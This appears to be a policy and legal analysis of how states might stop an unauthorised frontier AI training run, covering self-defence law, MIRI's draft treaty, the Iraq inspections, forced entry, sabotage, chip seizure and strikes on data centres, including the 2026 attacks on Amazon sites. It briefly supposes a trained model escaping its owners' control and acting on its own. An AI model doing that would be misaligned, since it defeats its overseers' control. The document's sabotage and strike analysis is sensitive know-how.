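A training run is not an armed attack under any of these readings, because it is computation inside the host's borders and does no violence to anyone abroad. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ reserved the term for the gravest uses of force and held that supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. The court also found that the law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. Breaching such a limit is unlawful but is not an armed attack.

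The acting state would have to argue that an attack is imminent. Suppose the site begins its 145-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. On the first day there is plenty of time for talks and sanctions, so Webster's test is plainly not met. On day 140 time is short, but the imminent event is the completion of a model. An attack would still require somebody to use the model as a weapon, or the model to escape its owners' control and act by itself.

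MIRI's argument implies that this distinction comes too late. If a superintelligence could not be stopped once it existed, the last chance for self-defence would come before training ended. This is the acting state's best legal argument, but it rests on predictions that nobody can verify. The state would have to show that the training run would produce such a system and that the system would then attack. The argument would fail for a run just over the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, since companies had already trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2025 and no government called those runs attacks.

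Even lawyers who accept only the *Caroline* test might be persuaded that force was lawful self-defence if an earlier version of the model had already damaged power grids abroad, or if the host had announced that it would use the finished model against a neighbour.

### The condemnation of Israel in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, called the raid anticipatory self-defence, but he said Iraq would otherwise have had several bombs within about four years, which left plenty of time for deliberation.

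Twelve days later, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. The British delegate more or less repeated Webster's test, saying that there had been no instant or overwhelming need for self-defence. The American delegate, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The vote therefore settled that Israel had no right to strike first in this case, but left open whether a state may ever do so.

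The Council also gave weight to Iraq's good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had been a party since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had testified that its safeguards there were working satisfactorily. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and urged Israel, which had never joined the treaty, to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. A host state found with 20,000 undeclared chips would get less sympathy, especially if the acting state had opened its own sites to inspectors, but the host's breach would not mean that an attack was imminent.

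Israel suffered little from the resolution. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq never received the redress. When Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, hardly any government complained. Israel said nothing about the raid for months, and Syria denied that the building was nuclear. Other governments' silence limited the diplomatic consequences for Israel, but it is weak evidence that they thought the raid was legal.

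### Article XII of MIRI's draft

The draft agreement does not leave all this to general law. In Article XII, Scher and colleagues declare that the development of superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defence under Article 51 may require acting first. They then authorise protective actions on these terms:

| Question | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threat? | credible evidence that someone is conducting, or imminently intends, forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence | the acting state |
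| Must it try milder steps? | yes, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations | the acting state |
| What may it do? | sabotage by cyber operations, seize chips, or disable or destroy hardware and facilities, as far as necessary and proportionate | the acting state |
| When must it stop? | when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the host verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state finds that the threat has passed | the coalition or the acting state |
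| Was it justified? | a review of every action | the Executive Council |

The acting state must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that explains the action's purpose, identifies its targets and commits the state to stop under stated conditions. The state may not use the action to seize territory or resources or to change the host's government. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders considerable freedom.

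In return, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the Executive Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the state that took it, make that state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions against it. In a web version of the text, *Article XII*, the council also reports its findings to a conference of all the parties.

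Article XII is looser than the *Caroline* test because it requires only that forbidden AI work be imminent, not an attack. The draft also presumes that unauthorised work aims at superintelligence, so evidence of the chips and of a large training run could also serve as evidence of purpose. The example site can pass the draft's training ceiling in 35 hours, so a government in a hurry could call almost any case time-sensitive and skip the required milder steps.

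Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force, which similar agreements usually leave implicit, because they think the agreement depends on deterrence and a clear threat deters better. They also wanted to write down limits that would make abuse harder. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran. These show that states sometimes use force to stop dangerous programmes, but they don't establish whether those states had the right to do so.

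### Can a host consent in advance?

If the host has joined the agreement, including Article XII, but now says that no one may interfere with its data centre, the acting state would reply that the host has already consented.

A state may consent to foreign troops on its territory, and Hathaway and colleagues argue that it may do so in advance, through a treaty that allows its neighbours to intervene in specified emergencies. The African Union's founding treaty has had such a clause since 2000, covering genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it whether or not the government agreed. Burundi objected, and a month later the African heads of state declined to send the troops.

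Many lawyers think the host state's consent must exist at the time of the intervention, so an objection from the host would end it. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and few lawyers doubt that some part of the ban on force is such a norm. But *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm* (Johnston, 2018) notes that nobody is sure which part, because the ban has exceptions for self-defence and for force under the Charter.

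This uncertainty could threaten MIRI's whole treaty. If a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is made, the Vienna Convention does not let the parties remove the conflicting clause and keep the rest. If a court found that Article XII was such a clause, the limits on chips and training would also be void. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading the article as permitting only what the Charter already permits. The drafters could reduce the risk by moving protective actions into a separate protocol.

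The acting state's best reply is that a promise is worthless if the promisor can cancel it when it is needed. The host joined the treaty freely, benefited from the other parties' restraint and could have withdrawn through the agreed procedure. This argument is persuasive if the treaty contains clear consent to a specific act, such as disabling chips at an undeclared site after a finding by inspectors. Article XII gives it less support, because the article relies mainly on self-defence and lets a single party decide when to act. The draft would have a stronger legal basis if each party expressly consented to the seizure of undeclared chips on its territory and a collective body had to approve each case.

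### Hosts that never joined

Article XII also covers states outside the agreement, but it cannot rely on their consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty imposes obligations on a third state only if that state expressly accepts them in writing. An outside state that trains a huge model has not breached the agreement, so the acting state cannot normally take countermeasures against it. Neither the outside state nor a patron that also stayed out has promised not to retaliate.

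Scher and colleagues could answer that self-defence never depended on a treaty. Article XII would then only record what the treaty's members believe about a right they already have, and commit them not to punish one another for using it. That commitment is lawful as far as it concerns sanctions between members, and it has some value because it reduces the risk that the United States and China would fight over a strike on a third country. But members can't turn a training run into an armed attack on themselves by agreeing to call it one. A rule against large training runs could in time become customary law and bind non-members too, if nearly all states followed it because they believed it was law. The Security Council could impose the same obligation much faster.

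Embargoes remain available against an outsider, because they are usually only retorsion.

### Who judges the acting state?

The acting state makes almost all the judgements in the table before anyone reviews them. It assesses its own intelligence, decides whether there is time for sanctions and chooses the weapon. A government with other reasons to attack the host could be too quick to find the evidence credible.

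International law has no police force, so a state that takes countermeasures or defends itself always makes the first judgment alone. Scher and colleagues would also require a public statement and a review with penalties, which is more than general law requires. They accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks is necessary for its security.

However, a serious flaw in the review is that the United States or China could bomb a data centre and then use its seat on the Executive Council to block any finding against itself. A smaller country that bombed one could be punished, unless it had an ally on the council. Any critical finding would also come after the chips had been destroyed.

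A review before the attack would help more. A run of 145 days leaves time for a panel of technical experts, excluding both the accuser and the accused, to spend a week on the evidence. The acting state could keep the right to skip the panel in a true emergency, but it would then face a heavier burden of proof after the attack. The review would give other governments a better basis for deciding whether to support the attack, though it would not restrain a government determined to strike.

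### A site run by a company

If a private firm runs the site, its conduct counts as the host state's own only under certain conditions. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, it does so if, among other cases, the firm exercises governmental powers, follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A minister's announcement that the national data centre will continue its work may count as adoption. Giving the firm a tax break or a cheap grid connection is not enough to make its conduct the state's own.

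If a private firm runs the facility and its conduct is not attributable to the host state, the host is still responsible for failing to stop the firm. MIRI's draft agreement requires each party to prevent forbidden research by private firms, as well as illegal training and undeclared chips. A state breaches a duty to prevent something when the event happens, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. The acting state could take countermeasures in response to that breach, but their aim would be to make the host government enforce its own laws, and they would have to end once it had closed the site and made any reparation it owed. The draft also covers work split between countries. If a company in one country hires an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments has to stop the part on its territory.

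A host state outside the agreement has only the general duties that bind every state. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This duty would cover a company launching cyberattacks from the site, but probably not one that was only training a model.

Using force against a private site is no easier to justify. The United States and some of its allies claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and relied on it against Islamic State in Syria from 2014. Other governments reject the doctrine, and even its supporters require an actual or imminent armed attack. They would also consider whether the state using force had told the host about the site and given it a chance to act.

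The company itself might recover nothing if the acting state destroyed its property during a war. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) describes a precedent from 1898, when American forces cut a British company's telegraph cables off Cuba during the war with Spain. Arbitrators refused compensation in 1923, partly because the company's contracts obliged it to carry Spanish government messages. Abuwasel expects claims over the Amazon data centres that Iranian drones hit in March 2026 to fail for similar reasons. A company whose building was bombed in peacetime would have a better case, especially if it came from a third country whose government would press the claim.

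## Forced inspection

When a host refuses inspectors and sanctions are working too slowly, the acting state may try to force an inspection. It can threaten force until the host consents, or send soldiers in without consent. The UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force, so either course requires the Security Council's authority or a sound claim of self-defence.

### What it takes to get in

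Both forms need a mandate that specifies where the inspectors may go and who gives them orders. Otherwise, inspectors will face a new dispute at every locked door. Both forms also need inspectors who can identify the hardware, because a soldier can find a room full of servers but may not be able to tell AI chips from ordinary processors.

To get consent by threat, the acting state needs forces that could plausibly carry out the threat, and it must keep them ready for as long as the inspections last. For armed entry, it needs troops who can reach the building and hold it against the host's army while the inspectors work. The inspection can be short if it only has to establish whether the site breaks the 16-chip limit. With eight chips to a server, inspectors could prove a breach by opening three servers. Counting all 20,000 chips at the example site would take 20 pairs of inspectors about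 21 hours, at ten minutes per server. Finding out what the chips had been computing could take weeks.

The acting state also has to decide beforehand what it will do if the host refuses. The obvious threat is to destroy the site, but this works best on hosts with nothing to hide. Suppose that the site is worth 10 to the host, and that an inspection would expose legitimate secrets worth 3. An innocent host opens the gate, because that costs it 3 and refusing costs it 10. A guilty host loses the site whatever it does, so it may as well refuse, keep its secrets and present itself as the victim of an attack. The acting state can change this by threatening something the host values more than the site, or by letting the host keep the chips under monitoring. If the monitored chips were worth 6 to the host, opening the gate would cost it 7 instead of 13. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

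### Iraq, 1991–1998

The longest test of forced inspection was in Iraq. In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. That April the Security Council's Resolution 687 made the ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest.

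Stephen Black, who had worked at UNSCOM's headquarters, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that the inspectors could go anywhere, copy or keep documents, question officials, take samples and fly over the country. Iraq accepted these terms because it had just lost a war, and few other host states will ever accept them.

Iraq still hid as much as it could. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors chased a convoy carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September a team found documents about the nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials held the team for five hours, took the documents and returned them only after censoring them. The next day the team found more documents elsewhere and refused to hand them over. Iraqi guards would not let the team leave with the documents, so the inspectors stayed in the car park for four days and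 gave interviews by satellite telephone. Iraq let them go, with the documents, after the Security Council threatened to act.

Garry Dillon, who later led the agency's team in Iraq, considers Iraqi cooperation on nuclear matters essentially adequate from then until August 1998. By October 1997 the agency had carried out some 500 site inspections, supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of factory space and removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium. UNSCOM made 272 inspection visits in the 1990s and surveyed more than 1,000 sites, according to *Winning Without War* (Cortright, Lopez and Millar, 2002). Its work forced Iraq to declare more than 80 Scud missiles and to add about 30,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, to its first declaration. UNSCOM's budget was about $30 million a year, although governments lent most of the staff and equipment.

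The biological weapons took much longer to uncover. Iraq denied having an offensive programme until 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with records showing it had imported tens of tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted to making anthrax and botulinum toxin and to loading such agents into bombs and missile warheads. So even inspectors with almost unlimited rights needed four years to expose the programme, and much of the proof came from suppliers abroad. Black adds that UNSCOM never felt able to say its knowledge was complete.

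### Why Iraq stopped cooperating

The Security Council had imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. Under Resolution 687, Iraq could export freely again once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But American officials said that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power. In Dillon's view, this destroyed Iraq's motivation to cooperate. The American position broke Schelling's rule that a target must expect the pressure to end when it gives in.

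The embargo also lost public support abroad because of the hardship it caused, although food and medicine were exempt and, from late 1996, the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for them. A 1999 survey implied that about half a million more young children had died than expected. Later surveys found no such rise, and researchers have since concluded that the Iraqi government tampered with the 1999 data.

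Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying, with some reason. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, writes that more than 30 governments gave it intelligence, though fewer than five did so regularly. Those governments wanted to know in return whether their information was right. From 1996 UNSCOM used listening equipment inside Iraq to find out how officials were moving hidden material. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes.

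Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in October 1998, and in December the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors just before the attack, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they never returned. The bombing punished Iraq for refusing inspections, but it left the country without disarmament inspectors for almost four years. In March 1999, a panel appointed by the Security Council judged that most of the banned programmes no longer existed.

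The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, traces this decision to the allegations of spying. UNMOVIC hired its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, which could give it intelligence but could not expect any in return. These rules made the inspectors more independent but gave intelligence agencies less reason to help them, and Iraq still refused to let them in.

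### The Carnegie proposal

In 2002 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, proposed "coercive inspections" as an alternative to invading Iraq. Its president, Jessica Mathews, argued that Saddam Hussein would never willingly give up his weapons but wanted above all to stay in power, so the Security Council should give him a choice between full inspections and being overthrown.

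Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, worked out the military side of forced inspections in Iraq. Troops would wait in Jordan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The chief inspector would choose the sites and decide which visits needed an armed escort. Before such a visit, the force commander would tell Iraq to ground its aircraft and keep its troops in place across the area, and would attack any that moved. If the inspectors could not enter safely, the chief inspector could withdraw them and have aircraft destroy the site. Boyd expected the disarmament to take less than two years, but he wanted no deadline because it would reward Iraq for delaying.

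RFE/RL (2002), an American-funded broadcaster, put the planned force at about 30,000 troops, while The Independent reported that Ekeus wanted 50,000. The plan used both forms of forced inspection. Iraq would first consent under threat, and the troops would break in wherever it broke the agreement.

In return the United States would promise not to invade as long as the inspections were working. Mathews called this promise the critical element. If Saddam expected an invasion whatever he did, he had every reason to keep any weapons he had. Patrick Clawson, who contributed to the study, liked the idea but doubted that Saddam would accept it. An unnamed diplomat from a country on the Security Council called it "lunacy", because civilian inspectors would not want to enter Iraq alongside soldiers.

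The first American and British draft of a new Council resolution, published by CASI, a British campaign group, included some of the plan. It would have let inspectors declare no-fly and no-drive zones, which UN forces or member states might have enforced. But according to the Iraq Inquiry, Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, told British officials in September that there was no intention to force inspections. She wanted to show Iraq that conditions had changed, and said it was "important to have things in the resolution to discard later".

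France and Russia objected mainly to another clause, which authorised any member state to use force if Iraq failed to comply. The final text, Resolution 1441, gave the inspectors immediate access to every site, including Saddam's palaces, and warned Iraq of "serious consequences". It did not create an inspection army. The Carnegie Endowment later claimed that the resolution contained the core of its plan. That is only half true, because the resolution included the threat but not the American promise, which a government that wanted Saddam gone could hardly have made convincingly.

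### Inspections under threat of invasion, 2002–2003

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, and inspections began on 27 November. By the time the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, they had made almost a thousand visits.

| Inspectors | Inspections | Sites | Sites nobody had inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 237 | 148 | 27 |

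According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, the International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission, found some banned items, such as empty chemical warheads, and supervised the destruction of 72 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and none of the mobile laboratories that American officials had described.

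Access was far better than in the 1990s. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that its teams arrived without notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing sign that Iraq had known they were coming. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, thought outside pressure might explain this, and The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* quotes him as doubting that Iraq would have let the inspectors in without the military build-up. The threat of force probably did get them in, but Iraq also had less to hide by 2002. Its cooperation therefore doesn't show that a threat would work as well on a host with something to lose.

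Private interviews went less well, and Iraqi scientists gave only 14 of the 54 that inspectors requested. Iraq also could not prove its claim that it had secretly destroyed its old weapons in 1991, because it had kept few records. It dug up the remains of one batch of 157 biological bombs, of which UNSCOM and UNMOVIC together could account for 128. Blix took care never to say that Iraq had no weapons. In *From a cold war to a cold peace* (2008) he explains that inspectors usually cannot prove that something does not exist, and that they listed many items as unaccounted for, whereas the invading governments claimed that Iraq was hiding them.

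On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months. Many members wanted to give him that time. But by then the United States and Britain had more than 200,000 troops near Iraq and did not want to keep them waiting through the summer. The military build-up that had made the inspections possible had also created the deadline Mathews and Boyd had warned against. The invasion began on 20 March.

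### What Iraq turned out to have

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq for well over a year. It could enter any building and question captured officials, so its work is the nearest thing to armed inspection on a national scale. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. The group also believed that Saddam hoped to start again once sanctions ended, a conclusion that defenders of the invasion still cite.

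American intelligence agencies said in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi exile known as Curveball, whom German officials, but not the CIA, had questioned. He later admitted making it up. Analysts also assumed that Iraq would behave as it had in 1991, so they took missing records and empty buildings as signs of concealment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* suggests that governments may have judged Iraq's compliance more on their assumptions about what inspections could achieve than on evidence.

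Iraq obstructed inspectors for years even though it had few banned weapons left. Saddam told his American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to stay unsure about his weapons, and he had good reason to fear that inspectors would help the United States find and kill him. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement on AI could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear agreements do. Without such a rule, every guilty host would refuse. But Iraq shows that a state may refuse because it is hiding a weakness or a military secret rather than a weapon, so a refusal is a fair reason for sanctions but weak grounds for war.

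The Survey Group's unlimited access had drawbacks too. Looters had stripped many sites, including the main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, before troops secured them. According to New York Press' *Hans Blix*, Blix argued that nobody working under an occupation could be as credible internationally as UN inspectors. People believed the group's main finding partly because it embarrassed the government that had paid for the search. If the group had announced large stockpiles, much of the world would have suspected it of planting them. Soldiers who seize a data centre would face the same suspicion, so they should bring neutral experts and film the search from the moment they enter.

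### Forcing a way into a data centre

Inspectors can find out what a site contains before anything is destroyed. If the building holds ordinary servers or a hospital's computers, they can apologise and leave it intact. A strike destroys the site whether or not it held an unauthorised facility, and often buries the evidence.

But the most important evidence in a data centre is easier to move than the evidence in Iraq, which was mostly bulky. The files of DeepSeek-R1 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so they could fit on a single portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send them abroad in less than ten minutes. Operators of large training runs also regularly save copies of the unfinished model because hardware often fails, and the host may keep some of these copies elsewhere.

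Closing the site does not make such a copy harmless. The draft allows up to sixteen H100s to go unmonitored, and together these have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model of that size. Troops who arrive during a training run can stop it, but the host could resume it from a saved copy if it had enough chips elsewhere.

Erasing the records is even quicker. If the host encrypts its disks, it can make everything on them unreadable in seconds by destroying the keys. The digital equivalent of Boyd's no-drive zone would be to cut the site's data cables before inspectors arrive. This would stop most last-minute copying, though not copying over a satellite link or onto a drive that an engineer carries out. It would also alert the staff, who could then destroy the keys.

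A host that wiped every disk would still leave a lot behind:

- The chips and cables would give the same evidence as in an agreed inspection, and the chips' serial numbers could lead investigators to the seller.
- Storage drives commonly keep a count of how long they have run and how much data anyone has written to them, and deleting files does not reset it.
- Electricity records could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP if the example site had used less than about 97 gigawatt-hours. Detailed records might also show the sudden rises and falls that occur when thousands of chips start and stop together during training.

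None of this would show what the model could do or where the copies were. Inspectors would have to interview the staff to find out, and the 14 interviews in Iraq are a discouraging precedent. Engineers are less likely to talk if soldiers have just forced their way in, and more likely to talk if their families are safe in another country.

### Forced and agreed inspection compared

| | Agreed inspection | Consent under threat | Armed entry |
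|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 24 hours after approval in MIRI's draft, but nine months at Kumchang-ri | 11 weeks in Iraq in 2002, from President Bush's speech at the UN to the first visit | hours at the site, after weeks or months of preparation |
| Information gained | hardware, plus records and staff if the host cooperates | the same rights on paper, but staff may be frightened or coached | hardware, and whatever the staff have not erased |
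| Risk to inspectors | low | detention, or being in the country when the threat turns into an attack | gunfire and sabotage |
| Repeatability | regular visits for years | for as long as the threat remains believable | probably one visit, unless troops stay |

In 11 weeks the example site could finish half of a 10^26 FLOP run, so a threat has to include a demand to switch the chips off at once. Armed entry is quicker only if troops are already close by, and the host will notice them gathering.

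Repeat visits matter because a host that passes one inspection can start training the next day. UNSCOM dealt with this by keeping monitors and cameras in Iraq for years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to verify their use. A host that consents to inspection under threat may accept such an arrangement if it comes to prefer it to living with the threat. After armed entry, the acting state would have to occupy the site, persuade the host to accept monitors, or disable the chips before its soldiers left. Removing the chips would be difficult because the servers weigh more than 300 tons.

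## Sabotage and military strikes

An acting state that can't get inspectors into the site, or won't risk their safety there, can try to disable the machines by secretly sabotaging them, seizing chips before they arrive, or bombing the building. Used this way, all three are what Schelling called brute force, so they can work even when no threat would persuade the host to comply. How long the effect lasts depends mostly on how quickly the host can replace what it lost.

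### Sabotage

A cyberattack that merely interrupts the computing delays the host very little, because the operators can restart from the last saved copy of the model and may lose only a few hours' work.

Sabotage can do much more damage if the host doesn't notice it. Ordinary faults of every kind unexpectedly stopped Meta's training of Llama 3 about eight times a day. Engineers at the example site might not suspect a foreign government if faults became somewhat more common, or if a finished model turned out worse than they had hoped. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges exploited similar confusion about the cause of failures. But the effect ends once the staff find the cause, and they will then check everything more carefully. Until then, the acting state can only guess how much training it has prevented.

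Physical sabotage does more damage, though a determined owner can repair it. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that made heavy water for German nuclear research at Vemork, in occupied Norway. The plant was producing again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, killing about twenty civilians and largely missing the heavy-water equipment, but the raid persuaded the Germans to move their remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, and fourteen Norwegians died. The Allies needed all three attacks to end a supply that came from a single known plant. (Germany was a long way from a bomb in any case.)

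### Seizing chips on the way

Seizing shipments works only while the host is still building, expanding or repairing the site. Three or four large cargo aircraft could carry all the example site's servers, so the acting state may have only a few shipments to intercept and must know about them in advance.

Governments catch some shipments. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and that it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At the 2025 price, $160 million would buy about 5,100 H100s, a quarter of the number at the example site.

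A seizure delays the host until another seller delivers. The delay could last weeks if a patron has chips to spare, and much longer if every maker of good chips has joined an embargo.

### Bombing

Bombing can destroy the chips, or it can stop the site by cutting off its power or cooling, which leaves most of the chips intact. The host state can bring in generators and portable cooling equipment within days or weeks. A new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, but a government can often move one from elsewhere on its grid. If the chips are destroyed, the host has to find someone to sell it more.

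A government with a suitable building, enough electricity and a stock of chips could perhaps replace the example site in about four months. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips.

The durations in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | What the host loses | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the computing | the training done since the last saved copy | hours or days |
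| Sabotage that the host doesn't notice | time, and confidence in the finished model | until the staff find the cause |
| Seizing chips in transit | the shipment | until another seller delivers |
| Destroying the power or cooling | the use of the site | days to months |
| Destroying the chips | the site's computing capacity | four months or more, and possibly years under an embargo |

### What the host still has afterwards

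A strike on the building doesn't destroy copies of the model that the host keeps elsewhere. Suppose bombs destroy all 20,000 chips on day 100 of the 145-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If the host has an up-to-date copy of the partly trained model, it has 45 days' work left on the same number of chips. If it has no copy, it has to start again. The table shows how long the remaining training would take with different numbers of chips, excluding the time needed to find and install them.

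| Chips the host can still use | With a saved copy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 45 days | 145 days |
| 5,000 | 180 days | 580 days |
| 2,000 | 450 days | 4 years |
| 16 | about 150 years | about 500 years |

A host with 5,000 hidden chips saves 400 days by keeping a copy. The host also benefits if the acting state waits. A strike on day 10 would leave 135 days' work, which 5,000 chips would need 540 days to finish. If the acting state spent 90 more days on diplomacy before bombing, the strike would delay the host by only 180 days. This is an argument for acting early, but most of the options that might make a strike unnecessary need those 90 days.

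If training has already finished, a strike can't undo it, and the sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored may be enough to run the model.

The engineers usually survive too, and keep their knowledge. If the computing needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year and the host can learn the new methods, then a year after the strike it needs about 6,700 chips (3,800 to 11,100 across the range of estimates given earlier) to do what 20,000 did before. Even if the strike destroys every chip, its effect therefore fades, unless restrictions on research slow progress in training methods.

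### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Governments had little experience of attacks on large commercial data centres until 2026. The United States and Israel began a joint offensive against Iran on 28 February, and on 1 March Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Abuwasel calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* relays Amazon Web Services' (AWS) account that drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another drone landed close enough to a third data centre, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to put out the fires caused further damage. AWS had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these could not stop drones.

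AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings so that one can take over if another fails. The attack impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so this backup failed. Three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported outages. According to Abuwasel, many of the affected companies did little business in the Middle East and had not realised that their computing ran there.

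The damage to the servers may have been modest at first. Centrum.cz, a Czech website relaying Business Insider's account of an internal AWS document, reported that the worst-hit building in Dubai had 14 racks out of service and another five damaged. Those 19 racks would be 3% of the example site, which would fill about 625 racks with four servers in each. But water had also got in and the cooling had failed, which can close a whole building. This is a second-hand report of an early assessment, so the numbers may be wrong.

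Further attacks interrupted the repairs. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* cites a Financial Times report of more damage in Bahrain in early April. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS lost a second zone that month, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

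Fighting resumed in July despite a June agreement to end the war. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this. According to Mehr News Agency's *Iran strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, the Guards said they were retaliating for an American attack on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power station. Three days later, RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026) reported their claim to have destroyed the last remaining Amazon building.

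Satellite images support part of Iran's claim. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that Bloomberg compared Iranian photographs with European satellite images and found damage at two sites, one of them a Bahraini telecoms company's building that housed Amazon equipment. The analyst Bloomberg consulted said the images could not show how extensive the damage was, so Clubic's headline overstates the evidence by using the word "détruit" (destroyed). The US government had asked two American satellite companies to restrict their sharper images of the region. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) points out that the Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the July strikes had little service left to interrupt.

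In mid-September AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three zones in the UAE, and that any data stored only there was lost. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* says most Bahrain customers had followed AWS's advice to move before the region failed in April. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) also described the sites as still offline.

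Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Iranian news agency ABNA reported in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that after Iran's strikes, AWS had restored five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. ABNA concluded that over 96% of the computing services were still down. A service is a product such as file storage or a database, so the figure doesn't mean that Iran destroyed 96% of the machines.

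### The attacks on Tehran

UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* relays a Bloomberg report that in early March the United States and Israel also hit data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Little is public about the damage.

According to Iranian media, a strike hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on 5 April. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites the Fars news agency as saying that the centre supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. In June the university estimated war damage to the whole university, not just the data centre, at $48.8 million, according to Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*. All these claims come from the Iranian side, and they don't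 include how much computing the centre had or how soon it was working again.

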